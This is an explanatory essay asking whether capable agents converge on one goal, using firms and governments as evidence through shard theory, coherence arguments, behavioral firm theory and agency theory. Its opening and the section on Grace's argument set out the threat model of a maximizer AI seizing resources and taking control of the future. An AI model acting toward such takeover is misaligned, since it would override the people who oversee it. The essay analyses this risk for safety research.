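# Corporations and States as Evidence on Whether Capable Agents Converge on a Single Goal

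## Why look to corporations and states to predict what an AI will value?

Value unification is the change from several separate, context-bound aims to one objective that governs all of an agent's choices. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree about whether growing capability causes this change. Some expect an AI system that starts with many aims to become a maximizer, an agent whose every choice can be described as getting as much as possible of one fixed quantity. Others expect it to remain a coalition, a set of aims that jointly guide the agent's choices but still favor different outcomes.

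Much of the worry about AI catastrophe depends on whether capable agents converge on a single goal. An agent that wants as much as possible of one thing has a reason to acquire almost anything that would yield more of it, which puts it in conflict with everyone else who needs the same resources. An agent with many limited aims may have no such reason. AI systems are new and change from year to year, so their track record is short, whereas corporations and states have left centuries of records. Corporations and states also plan, compete and do things no individual could, which makes them the closest older analogue to a very capable artificial agent.

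### An agent with many aims

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022 to explain human values, is one account of how an agent could come to have many aims. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as learned influences on decisions that are active in some contexts and not in others. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center activates, and the thoughts that led up to the moment, such as the decision to tell a joke, gain strength and generalize. After enough such events, the person has something like a friendship shard, which steers behavior among friends but has little to do with how they fill in a tax return.

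*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) also applied the idea to artificial neural networks. In its example, a baby happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers an inborn reward, and a crude rule strengthens whatever his brain was computing over the last half minute or so. Computations that help him find lollipops gain strength again on later occasions, while random twitches mostly do not. The baby ends up with many rough stand-ins for reward instead of one accurate representation of it.

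Once the shards are more sophisticated, Udell models them as players in a negotiation. For example, someone turns down a place at a prestigious law school because the career would feed an egotistical streak that the rest of her values oppose. If the shards negotiated perfectly, he argues, the whole person would behave roughly like a maximizer of one blended utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. If they negotiated poorly, she might swing between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars.

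Shard theory therefore leaves open whether an agent becomes unified. The agent starts with several separate influences on its behavior, and what it becomes depends on how well conflicts among them are resolved. Udell thought the theory would probably not succeed, and at the end of 2022 it still lacked a precise definition of a shard. But one can think of an agent as a bundle of context-bound influences without accepting the theory's account of how they form.

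### Two arguments for unification

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of goals. The coherence argument starts from the fact that an agent without it can lose things it values and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This agent will pay a tiny sum to swap its apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It ends up with its original apple and less money. Theorems in economics generalize the example by showing that an agent that avoids every predictable loss of this kind behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

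In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that an AI able to inspect and change its own program would look for every inconsistency that anyone might one day exploit, and would remove each one unless the drawbacks were too great. This process would end in a rational economic agent with one utility function. Omohundro also remarked that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, so the argument bears on coalitions in particular. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives who disagree about everything. One week it expands into textiles, and the next it cuts whatever lies outside its central business. Even if the three never scheme against each other, much of their effort cancels out.

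This pressure might be so weak as to be "often irrelevant". AI Impacts points out that to reform itself, an agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to bother with, take that loss as a reason to change, and have the power to change its own preferences. Reform can also fail to remove the inconsistency. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, treats bananas and oranges as equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it ranks oranges against pears and decides to treat them as equal, but its preferences are still circular.

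The AI researcher Rohin Shah raises a more basic objection. Any sequence of actions maximizes some utility function, namely the one that rates that sequence highest, so coherence alone rules nothing out. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that real agents do not reform themselves at random. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on a fixed price, say twelve, and is very unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as a wish to ride a dolphin. This seems right, but it also limits what the argument can establish. The reformed agent still values both colors. It is unified in the sense that one fixed exchange rate governs its choices, and such an agent may look nothing like the single-minded machine of popular accounts.

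Omohundro argued that rivals have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and profit from them, and that natural selection likewise tends to remove irrational behavior from a species. Selection pressure, the tendency of competition to remove some kinds of agent and let others survive or spread, could then leave a population of maximizers even if no agent noticed or corrected its own inconsistencies.

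Competition rewards performance, though, and single-minded agents may or may not perform best. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a market that favors delegation, where traders who hand their decisions to programs that nobody understands drive out the traders who do not. Grace doubts that buyers will want strict maximizers, since a maximizer whose goal is slightly wrong can do its owner great damage. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. A machine that tidied a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes might sell very well and have no tendency to become more coherent.

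Biology is harder to reconcile with the competition argument. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay self-described as low-confidence speculation, points out that natural selection favored only the spread of an animal's genes, yet mammals, including humans, came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. This happened even though the selection was very long and severe.

### Grace's argument from corporations

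Katja Grace, who also wrote the AI Impacts page, took the comparison with corporations furthest. She first sets out what she calls the basic case for AI catastrophe, which has three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful, because training may produce them by accident, and because coherence arguments push in that direction.
2. Their goals are likely to be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Harmless goals are hard to find and hard to instill, while goals that pay for a time and then turn destructive are easy to find.
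3. Such systems would take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power, because they would be far more intelligent than people.

Grace then restates the argument with corporations in place of AI systems, and nearly all of it still applies, apart from a few pieces such as the reference to machine learning. Goal-directed behavior is valuable in corporations. Nobody knows how to give a corporation an objective that captures what people care about, and one that pursued revenue alone might prosper for years before it had enough influence to harm society openly. Corporations can also draw on far more ability than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should be about to ruin the future. Few people believe this, although many think corporations cause real problems, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

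If the basic case also leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it is missing something, but Grace does not settle what. She suggests three possibilities: people make up corporations and can partly restrain them, corporations are not smart enough, or they are not coherent enough. Anyone defending the basic case has to say which of these protects us from corporations and then show that AI will lack it.

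Levine plausibly attributes large institutions' rough alignment with human interests to the fact that they consist of humans, and thinks their goals may drift once AI agents make up most of a company or an army. On intelligence, Grace's own essay gives a good reason to take organizations seriously. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability. On this view, an AI system somewhat smarter than a person would still fall well short of a large organization. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, has argued that corporations in turn fall far short of a superintelligence.) That leaves coherence, where the record of organizations can be informative. If firms and states are not maximizers, the reason might be peculiar to groups of people, or it might apply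 to capable agents generally.

One reply to Grace is that she picked the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation, and anyone who expects the most powerful AI systems to be the most dangerous should compare them to the most powerful human organizations. Governments have a worse record than corporations. They have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have seized enormous power over their own populations, with disastrous results. Corporations might have behaved no better if governments had allowed them arsenals of their own. But no government has ever ruled everybody, and none has lasted forever. Including governments makes Grace's argument less reassuring, though it does not turn it into support for the basic case.

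### Capability, harm and unity

This exchange conflates three claims about organizations: that they are highly capable, that they do great harm, and that they have one goal. The Manhattan Project is evidence of capability and nuclear arsenals are evidence of harm, but neither is much evidence on whether organizations have one goal. A navy and an air force that detest each other can both press for more warheads for different reasons, and the warheads are as deadly as they would be if the two services shared a goal. Conversely, a small religious order may have one goal and harm nobody.

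The claims do connect, because whether a very capable AI has a single goal affects how dangerous it is. Grace observes that the second step of the basic case works because a utility maximizer has an interest in controlling nearly everything, whereas an agent that merely tends to bring about some outcome need not seize every opportunity to do so. But there is little doubt that organizations are capable, and even if they are also harmful, that wouldn't settle whether an agent's aims become more unified as it grows more capable. Only the claim that organizations have one goal is at issue here.

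### Three tests of unity

The prediction test is whether one objective can predict what an organization does across its departments and over time. An observer has to state the objective in advance, because Shah's point about utility functions applies to firms as much as to machines. Anyone can say a company has successfully maximized "long-run value" if the phrase's meaning shifts to fit each decision. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* gives a usable standard, that a single fixed utility function over states of the world should describe the agent's decisions well.

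The trade-off test checks whether an organization exchanges one good thing for another at consistent rates. Economists have an exact version, which *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using on AI systems. Suppose an agent repeatedly spends a budget, buying the bundle *x<sub>t</sub>* at prices *p<sub>t</sub>* on occasion *t*. If it could have afforded another bundle *x<sub>s</sub>* at those prices, that is, if *p<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>s</sub> ≤ p<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>t</sub>*, its choice reveals that it likes *x<sub>t</sub>* at least as well as *x<sub>s</sub>*. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if *x<sub>t</sub>* ranks at least as high as *x<sub>s</sub>*, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, then *x<sub>t</sub>* did not cost strictly less than *x<sub>s</sub>* when the agent bought *x<sub>s</sub>*. Afriat's theorem states that choices obey this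 axiom if and only if they all maximize a single well-behaved utility function.

A hypothetical firm divides 10 units of money between advertising and research each year. In the first year advertising costs 1 per unit and research costs 2, and the firm buys 2 units of advertising and 4 of research. The next year the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 of advertising and 2 of research. In each year the other year's bundle would have cost only 8. The firm has thus ranked each bundle strictly above the other, and no single objective of this kind explains both purchases. A standard index measures the severity of the contradiction by the largest fraction of the budgets at which it disappears. The index is 0.8 for this firm and 1 for a perfectly consistent one.

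A high score is limited evidence. Many different utility functions can fit the same data, and a consistent objective can still be a terrible one, as Andrews stresses. He also recommends testing an AI system within one role at a time, since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Value unification is a claim about agreement across roles, so a test of an organization has to pool the choices of its departments. An advertising office and a laboratory may each be consistent on their own but contradict each other. Historical records rarely include the clear budgets and prices that a formal test needs, so the best available test is usually an informal one, such as checking whether a government will spend as much to save a life on the roads as in its hospitals.

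The pressure test checks whether behavior becomes more unified as competition, war or scarcity intensifies. Both arguments for unification predict that it should, because the waste caused by inconsistency does more harm when there is less to spare. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* calls for similar evidence about AI, in the form of demonstrations that systems become more coherent with longer training or greater scale. Size and pressure need to be considered separately, since a firm may have grown large because it faces few rivals. Changes in a population also need to be separated from changes in its members. If bankruptcy removes the least consistent firms, the survivors will look more unified on average even if none of them has changed how it makes decisions.

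## How does a large firm set its goals?

Standard economic theory assumes that a firm has one goal, profit. Such a firm would pass every test of unity, because profit would predict its decisions and its departments would trade one good for another according to what each added to profit. In the 1950s Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, began studying how managers actually make decisions. Their book, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), describes a company with several goals that its managers never fully reconcile. Argote and Greve (2007), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, rank it among the most influential management books of all time.

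Cyert and March wanted a theory of how firms make decisions, and they put conflicts of interest at its center. They did not mean to overthrow the economists' theory of the firm. As Augier (2013) explains in *Behavioral theory of the firm*, economists used that theory to work out how prices and output respond to changed conditions, and for this they could ignore what went on inside the firm.

### Buying agreement

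Cyert and March argued that a group of people, unlike an individual, does not have goals, so anyone who speaks of a company's goal has to explain where it comes from. They described the company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers. A machinist may want steady hours, a shareholder dividends, and a sales manager a wider range of products.

In a large firm, bargaining over who gets what also determines what the firm will try to do. Cyert and March pointed out that many side payments, the economists' term for inducements to cooperate, are promises about policy. A head of engineering might support a merger on condition that the research budget stays intact, and a sales manager might back a new president who agrees to keep an unprofitable product line. An older answer was that the owner's goal becomes the firm's goal because workers and lenders stop caring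 what the firm does once the owner pays them wages and interest.

On this account, a firm's goals are largely a collection of such promises. Managers made them at different times to different people, and nobody had to check that they fit together. Budgets and job descriptions then carry them forward, since most managers start from last year's budget and argue only about the changes. But no contract covers everything that might come up. *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) summarizes the process as one in which individuals and groups keep renegotiating their interests, and consistency is hard to reach and keep.

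### Five goals and no exchange rate

In *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) lists the five goals that Cyert and March's coalition bargains over: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Factory managers care about the production goal, which keeps output high and steady enough to avoid layoffs and overtime. Sales staff and customers want the inventory goal high so that goods are in stock. The sales and market-share goals matter most to sales staff and to senior managers who compare the firm with its rivals. Shareholders press for profit, as do managers who need funds for new projects. Supporters press these goals with varying force, and the goals keep changing.

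The firm's goals also conflict. A large inventory helps sales but ties up money and so reduces profit. If demand falls, steady production fills the warehouse, but cutting production to keep inventory down leaves factory workers idle.

A profit maximizer would set its inventory by asking what an extra unit is worth in profit. Cyert and March's firm doesn't need this calculation because each of its five goals is a level to reach. Managers can accept any plan that meets all five, without deciding how much profit a gain in market share is worth. Simon, a colleague of Cyert and March at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

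### How good is good enough?

The level that counts as good enough on a goal is its aspiration level, and it moves with experience. In Cyert and March's rule, the new aspiration is a weighted sum of the old aspiration, the firm's own latest result and the latest result of comparable firms:

*A<sub>new</sub> = a · A<sub>old</sub> + b · (own result) + c · (comparable firms' result)*, where *a + b + c = 1*.

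If a firm gives weights of 0.6 to its previous goal, 0.3 to its own performance and 0.1 to the performance of comparable firms, and it aimed for 100, achieved 80 and saw comparable firms achieve 110, it will next aim for 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 110 = 95. The firm's own shortfall lowers the goal by six points, and its rivals' success raises it by one. The goal changes slowly because the previous goal has the largest weight.

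The shortfall of 20 also sets off a search for a remedy. Cyert and March call the search problem-driven because it starts when a result disappoints and ends when someone finds an acceptable fix, without anyone comparing everything the firm might do. People look first near the symptom and near what the firm already does, so if sales are low, managers ask the sales department to try harder or adjust a price. If that doesn't work, they search more widely and tend to look where resistance is weakest, for example in a department that can't easily show what it contributes.

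If the search fails, the goal keeps falling. Suppose the firm earns 80 every year while comparable firms earn 110. Its aspiration falls from 95 to 92, then to 90.2, and eventually settles at 87.5. The firm remains a little dissatisfied because its rivals' results keep the goal above its own earnings. If it based its goal only on its old aspiration and its own results, the goal would fall to 80, and the firm would meet it without earning any more.

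Basing goals on past results is hard to square with maximizing. If two identical firms both earn 90 this year, but one aims for 95 because it used to do well and the other aims for 85, the first will search for improvements and the second won't, although the same improvements are available to both. Maximizing could explain part of this difference, since past results are some evidence of what is possible and the firm with the better history has more reason to expect a search to succeed. That may be why the rule works tolerably well. But the goal is a poor forecast of what the firm can achieve, because it drops after every bad year, even if the cause was neglect that the managers could easily have put right.

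Cyert and March built these ideas into a simulated market with two firms. A simulated firm that expects to miss its profit goal re-examines its costs, then demand, and lowers the goal if neither helps. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* (Prietula and Watson, 2000) experimented with this simulation by letting the two firms differ in only one routine at a time, such as how strongly a firm adjusts its price when its goals conflict or when it first misses its profit goal. Firms that reacted more strongly had higher costs, partly because of changes in their slack and internal pressure. Prietula and Watson also compared the simulated market with eight facts that economists had established about industries with few sellers. It was consistent with five and partly consistent with two more. So satisficing firms can produce familiar market patterns, though maximizing firms might produce many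 of them too.

### One goal after another

In a firm, people usually agree on enough to keep working together and leave the underlying disagreement unresolved, which Cyert and March call the quasi-resolution of conflict. People do this partly by dividing up decisions, so that the sales department decides sales questions and the factory decides factory questions, and partly by accepting any plan that is good enough on each goal. They also deal with conflicting goals one after another instead of trading them off together, which Cyert and March call sequential attention.

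At a hypothetical umbrella manufacturer, the sales manager has promised shops any of forty models at short notice, while the production manager wants long runs of a few models because every changeover stops the machines. In April shops complain about late deliveries, so the president tells the factory to switch models more often. This cuts delivery time by five days and adds $30,000 to annual costs. By October the complaints have stopped and the factory is over budget, so the president tells it to go back to long runs. The five days of delay return, but the firm saves only $10,000 of the added cost because it keeps some of the staff it hired for the changeovers.

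Both managers have won once, and neither has given up anything in principle. Nobody ever asked how much a day of delay is worth. In April the firm paid $6,000 to save a day, and in October it gave up a day for $2,000. It ends the year with the same delivery time and costs that are $20,000 higher, much like the agent that pays for a series of swaps and gets its original apple back. (If shops really did care three times as much about speed in spring, the two decisions could be consistent. To show that a firm is incoherent, an observer has to know that circumstances did not change.)

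The conflict persists because the president deals with its two sides at different times, as a delivery problem in April and a cost problem in October. If the two managers had been forced to agree on how much to spend to avoid delays, they would have discovered how far apart they were, and one of them would have permanently lost the argument.

Simon thought that authority did much to settle such trade-offs. In his view, the hierarchy implicitly weighs competing demands and puts the good of the whole organization first, according to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations. A strong president could perhaps make every department trade delays against costs at the same rate. But the president learns about delays and costs largely from the two managers, who have reasons to slant their reports, and needs both of them to stay. March compared the executive to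 a political broker, and a broker who settled every question of principle would soon lose partners.

Sequential attention works best, though, if the goals are loosely connected, so that the firm can pursue one for a while without doing much damage to another. *Content and process* describes work by Hu and Bettis (2018) on carmakers' goals of safety, efficiency and reliability, which depend on the same technology. A change that improves one may improve or harm another, and they conclude that this can cause severe confusion and stall coordination. The review also discusses a study by Salvato and Rerup (2018) of the development of new products with goals for both design and efficiency. A routine usually prevents conflict because everyone who carries it out tacitly agrees to play a part, but Salvato and Rerup found that this truce breaks down if the routine has to serve several goals.

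### The cushion

Organizational slack is whatever a firm holds or pays out beyond what it needs to keep its members participating. It includes dividends larger than shareholders insist on, wages higher than needed to keep workers from leaving, and departments that grow because nobody checks whether the growth is justified.

Suppose the umbrella manufacturer takes in $10 million and could keep everyone on board for $9 million. The remaining $1 million pays for a second designer, a generous returns policy and a spare production line. With the spare line, the factory can have long runs and the shops can have their forty models. If revenue falls to $9.3 million the next year, only $300,000 is left, the spare line goes, and the old quarrel returns. Cyert and March thought that success tends to breed slack and that slack makes scarcity less noticeable. It also steadies the coalition over time.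 In good years it soaks up money that would otherwise raise everyone's demands, and in bad years the firm can cut it before it has to cut anything that members would leave over. (Many economists expect competition to remove slack.)

Slack complicates the pressure test. In a bad year, a firm may close its spare line, cut its designers and review every expense, and it will look far more single-minded from outside. Yet its members may want exactly what they wanted before and just have less to share. Once revenue recovers, the slack can build up again. A change in the members' aims would presumably outlast the bad year.

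Cyert and March's treatment of innovation shows a weakness in their theory. If firms search for new ideas when they have problems, unsuccessful firms should innovate more than successful ones. According to Pitelis, Cyert and March reported that the evidence available to them did not support this. They proposed that slack also leads to innovation, because a firm with money to spare can fund projects it would reject in lean times, provided some group inside the firm wants them strongly enough. This is plausible, but if both problems and slack can lead to innovation, almost any relation between success and innovation will fit the theory unless one can say in advance which firms will innovate for which reason.

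Pitelis tries to explain how firms use their slack, or spare resources, by combining the theory with that of the economist Edith Penrose, whose 1959 book on the growth of firms leaves out internal conflict. Penrose observed that people become faster at their work, which leaves a firm with spare capacity that it can use at almost no extra cost. Managers want to use this capacity profitably, so the firm expands. On the combined account, a firm with cooperative members and strong rivals will use its slack for innovation, while a firm with bitter internal disputes and weak rivals will use it to keep the peace. Pitelis acknowledges that slack and internal conflict are hard to measure, so this remains a proposal. It does suggest that a firm with spare resources need not be divided. In Penrose's account, those resources serve something close to a single goal, the greatest feasible profit in the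 long run.

### Rules in a department store

Cyert and March also studied actual decisions, including those of a department store that priced its merchandise and forecast its sales by rules of thumb. Dria's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, an online excerpt from the book, gives the forecasting rules. Departments planned for six months at a time. Cyert and March report that a naive rule predicted the departments' sales estimates with "substantial accuracy" by taking the total for the same six months of the previous year and subtracting half of one month's sales.

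Other rules covered the individual months, which mattered more for advance orders:

- For February, March and April, the department copied last year's weekly sales, lined up by Easter, so that the seven weeks before this Easter matched the seven weeks before the last one.
- For August and September it did the same with the opening date of the public schools.
- For May, June, October, November and December it used last year's figure.
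- For January and July it used half of last year's figure, rounded to the nearest $100.

The rules are consistent if the planning periods ended in July and January. A department that sold $600,000 from February to July of last year, including $80,000 in July, would forecast $560,000, and the whole reduction would come from cutting the July figure in half.

Cyert and March explain the low forecasts by the incentives inside the store. Within limits, a department was not penalized for forecasting too little. If it forecast too much, it could be faulted for missing its forecast or for receiving more money than it could spend. The forecast in the store's plans was therefore partly a way to avoid blame. This did limited harm because the total order did not depend much on an accurate forecast.

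This is a success for the prediction test, but the estimates are predictable because the department follows a set of habits. An observer who knew last year's sales and the date of Easter could predict the department's forecast without knowing the store's objectives. A profit maximizer that found careful forecasting too expensive might also use a simple rule, but it would have less reason to choose one that protects departments from criticism. Still, these rules come from a single store, and other firms may take their forecasts more seriously.

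### When several goals fail at once

Cyert and March's formula combines a firm's own past results and those of its rivals into one aspiration. Later researchers often keep the two apart because they can give opposite answers. A firm that earned 100 last year and 105 this year, while comparable firms earned 110, has improved but is behind its rivals. *Content and process* reports that managers facing such mixed results may disagree about whether there is a problem, and that some interpret the results in whichever way flatters them. According to the review, Ye and colleagues (2021) found that doing better than other firms can discourage search, whereas doing better than one's own past can encourage it. The second finding is hard to reconcile with a theory in which search starts with failure.

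Other studies look at firms that fall short on several goals at once. Gaba and Greve (2019) examined how airlines change their fleets in response to safety and profit results. The goals conflict, at least in the short term, because replacing an aircraft model with a poor safety record is expensive. Gaba and Greve found that unprofitable airlines respond more to a bad safety record than profitable ones do. They would respond less if airlines dealt with their most pressing financial problem first, or replaced aircraft only when they had money to spare. Gaba and Greve suggest that trouble on both goals makes managers fear for the airline's survival, and that safety then takes priority because an accident could destroy the company.

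Rowley and colleagues (2016) seem to have found the reverse. They studied firms that received public ratings of their corporate governance (how a board oversees management). A low rating puts pressure on a firm to adopt the practices that the raters favor, but firms with both a low rating and low profits were the least likely to adopt them. Both results make sense if managers under threat rank their goals by what could ruin the firm, since a crash can ruin an airline but few companies fail because of a governance score.

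These findings modify Cyert and March's picture of attention moving from one complaint to the next, because the seriousness of one shortfall affects the response to another. Under pressure, firms appear to put some goals ahead of others. This is only a modest step toward unity, because ranking safety above governance ratings in a crisis doesn't determine how much safety a firm would trade for a given profit in ordinary years.

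Obloj and Sengul (2020) found that the more goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on any one of them. This held for market share, cost and exports but not for revenue or profit margin. The review attributes the exceptions to revenue and margin depending less on the other goals.

### Is it a mistake?

Machlup defended the profit-maximizing firm by comparing it to a driver who overtakes a truck. A theorist might describe the driver as estimating the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, then calculating whether there is room to pass, though real drivers just size up the situation and go. The theory can still predict that fog will slow traffic, but not whether a particular driver will slow down. Machlup joked that a behavioral theory of driving would study the argument in the car, with the mother and daughter against passing and the son urging his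 father on.

His defense is sound for his purpose, which was to explain how large numbers of firms respond to a change in conditions. He granted that it fails when there are only a few firms. But in making it he concedes that a particular company may not maximize profit. An industry may respond to a new tax much as profit maximizers would even though none of its firms is one.

Whether sequential attention is a mistake for an individual firm depends partly on how hard it would be to balance all its goals at once. Five goals have ten possible exchange rates between them, and each would need evidence and would go out of date. Alternating loses the umbrella manufacturer $20,000, but it is still sensible if a lasting compromise would take more than $20,000 worth of managers' time. The case for alternating is weaker if the goals are tightly connected, as in Hu and Bettis's car companies, or if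 neglecting one for a season could do permanent damage.

This defense treats the problem as one of limited attention, but Cyert and March's core ideas included unresolved conflict as well as limited information and calculation. If the umbrella managers alternate only because they lack the time to work out the trade-off, better accounts and faster analysis should lead them to settle on one price for a day of delay. If they alternate because the sales manager and the production manager want different things, the two may keep disagreeing even with a better estimate of that price. Obloj and Sengul's result fits either explanation, since extra goals could spread attention more thinly or create more disputes. A better test would be to observe what managers do after a firm improves its information but leaves its departments and their incentives unchanged.

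## How far do firms depart from maximizing profit?

People who want different things can still run a company that earns nearly as much as it could. Cyert and March's account of the firm as a coalition leaves open how much profit the firm loses to its members' conflicting aims, and who bears the loss. Jensen and Meckling took up both questions in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They complained that economists treated the firm as a black box that maximizes profit, and had almost no theory of how the conflicting objectives of the people inside could lead to that result.

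### The cost of acting for someone else

Jensen and Meckling defined the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among workers, suppliers, lenders, customers and shareholders. They saw a firm's behavior as the balance these people reach, much as the price of wheat is the balance that buyers and sellers reach. They thought it was as wrong to credit a firm with intentions as to credit the wheat market with them. Unlike Cyert and March, they assumed that each individual in the firm is a maximizer. In their view, even Simon's satisficing manager might be maximizing if one counts the cost of gathering information and making decisions.

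Firms fall short of maximum profit because of the principal-agent problem. It is hard to get someone who acts for you to pursue your aims when theirs differ and you cannot see everything they do. Owners spend money watching and restraining managers (monitoring), and managers spend money reassuring owners (bonding). Some value is still lost because managers do not decide exactly as owners would wish. Jensen and Meckling called this the residual loss.

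Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $10 million. She would enjoy a grand office that costs $100,000 and does nothing for sales, but it is worth only $60,000 to her, so she doesn't buy it. She then sells half the shares and stays on as manager. She now buys the office, because the new shareholders bear half the cost and her share is only $50,000. The company is then worth $9.9 million. If the buyers expected this, they paid $4.95 million for their half instead of $5 million. Her cash and remaining shares are together worth $9.9 million, so she has borne the full $100,000 cost of an office worth $60,000 to her. She would have done better to pay an outside auditor $15,000 to convince the buyers that she would not buy the office.

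Jensen and Meckling proved this result in general. When buyers correctly foresee how a manager will behave, the fall in the firm's value lands entirely on the owner who sells. The owner will sell anyway if the cash is worth enough to her elsewhere, so a firm can fail to maximize its value even though nobody involved could have made a better deal. (If buyers are naive, they pay too much and bear part of the loss themselves.)

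The founder might not have maximized profit even before the sale. If the office had been worth $120,000 to her, she would have bought it as sole owner. Jensen and Meckling's list of such benefits includes the respect of employees, charitable gifts, and a computer larger than the work requires. Even a company controlled by one person can thus be run for several goals, with profit only one of them.

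The same problem arises at every level of a firm. A chief executive needs the cooperation of division heads but cannot control them perfectly, so Jensen and Meckling expected them to divert some resources to their own ends. This could affect how a firm divides its investment budget. A company might have $40 million to invest, an electronics division that can earn 15 percent on all of it, and a furniture division that can earn 9 percent. Giving everything to electronics would earn $6 million a year, while splitting the money equally would earn $4.8 million. The chief executive might still split it, because the head of furniture would otherwise resign or fight every other decision. If that conflict would cost more than $1.2 million a year, the split is good for the company, though an outside observer would see a dollar earning 15 percent in one division and 9 percent in the other. The observer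 would also need to know what each division could have earned on the next dollar, which company accounts rarely show.

### One score or none

In 1976 Jensen and Meckling warned that asking what a firm's objective function should be was "seriously misleading", because it treats the firm as a person. Yet in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), Jensen argued that a firm should maximize its total long-run market value. The two positions are compatible if the first describes how firms work and the second prescribes how to judge the people who run them. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), an appraisal of his career, finds the same idea behind all his work, that people have different interests and organizations have to manage the costs of the resulting conflicts.

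Jensen argues that purposeful behavior requires a single-valued objective, because it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension at once. For example, a manager told to maximize both profit and market share may have to choose between a plan that yields a profit of $12 million and a 20 percent share and one that yields $10 million and 25 percent. The orders don't determine which plan is better, so the manager can pick either for private reasons and then cite the goal it serves. Adding goals for employees, suppliers and the community gives the manager more excuses, until the goals in effect no longer guide the decision.

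Jensen made the same criticism of the Balanced Scorecard, a popular management tool that tracks several kinds of performance. He thought it could help managers understand what drives value, but he opposed basing pay on it because it gives no single score that separates good performance from bad. Under his compromise, enlightened value maximization, managers attend to customers, employees and every other group with a stake in the firm, and when those groups' interests conflict, they choose what most increases the firm's long-run value.

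The logical step proves less than Jensen wanted. A formula that awards one point for each million dollars of profit and half a point for each percentage point of market share gives each plan a single score, and it ranks the second plan higher, by 22.5 points to 22. As a matter of logic, then, a maximizer needs exchange rates between goals, but its goal doesn't have to be market value. Jensen's case for market value relied on a separate economic claim, that society is best off when each firm maximizes its value, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities (effects on outsiders, such as pollution). A manager can also be purposeful without maximizing anything. If he has five minimum levels to reach, he can fail to reach them, and the owners can hold him to them. Jensen is right, however, that minimum levels don't determine which of two acceptable plans to choose.

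Some economists accept that a firm should have a single objective but dispute which one. Hart and Zingales (2022) observe that shareholders increasingly press companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes for actions that may reduce market value. If the owners of a chemical company would give up some money for a cleaner river, a manager who maximizes its market value is not doing what they want. Maximizing the owners' welfare is still one goal, but it is much harder to state, especially when the owners disagree.

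Some critics reject a single objective altogether. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, dropped its support for shareholder primacy and declared that companies should serve all stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, 2020). If Jensen was right, companies that acted on this declaration should have lost their sense of direction. This is hard to test because the signatories may not have acted on it. Bebchuk and Tallarita reviewed their corporate documents and argued that the companies had changed nothing significant.

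Obloj and Sengul's study of firms with many goals is a better test of Jensen's claim that having several objectives amounts to having none. It supports him only in part, because extra goals did not hold back profit margins. If he were right, margins should have suffered too.

The most practical difficulty is that nobody can observe long-run value when a decision is due. Investors and boards instead judge managers by what they can see, mainly the share price and quarterly earnings, and managers can pursue these at the expense of long-run value.

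### Ten cents below the forecast

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked senior finance executives how far they would go to report the earnings that investors expect. They received usable answers from 401 companies and interviewed 20 executives at length. One question described a company whose capital costs it 12 percent a year. Near the end of a quarter, the company finds a project with a 16 percent return and no more than the usual risk. Taking the project would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expect $1.90 a share.

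| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project and its cost are the same in every row, so a firm that maximized long-run value would take it every time. But the average probability of taking it falls by 21 points once taking it means missing the forecast. The executives thus weigh the same 10 cents differently depending on where the forecast lies, which is the kind of inconsistency the trade-off test is meant to detect.

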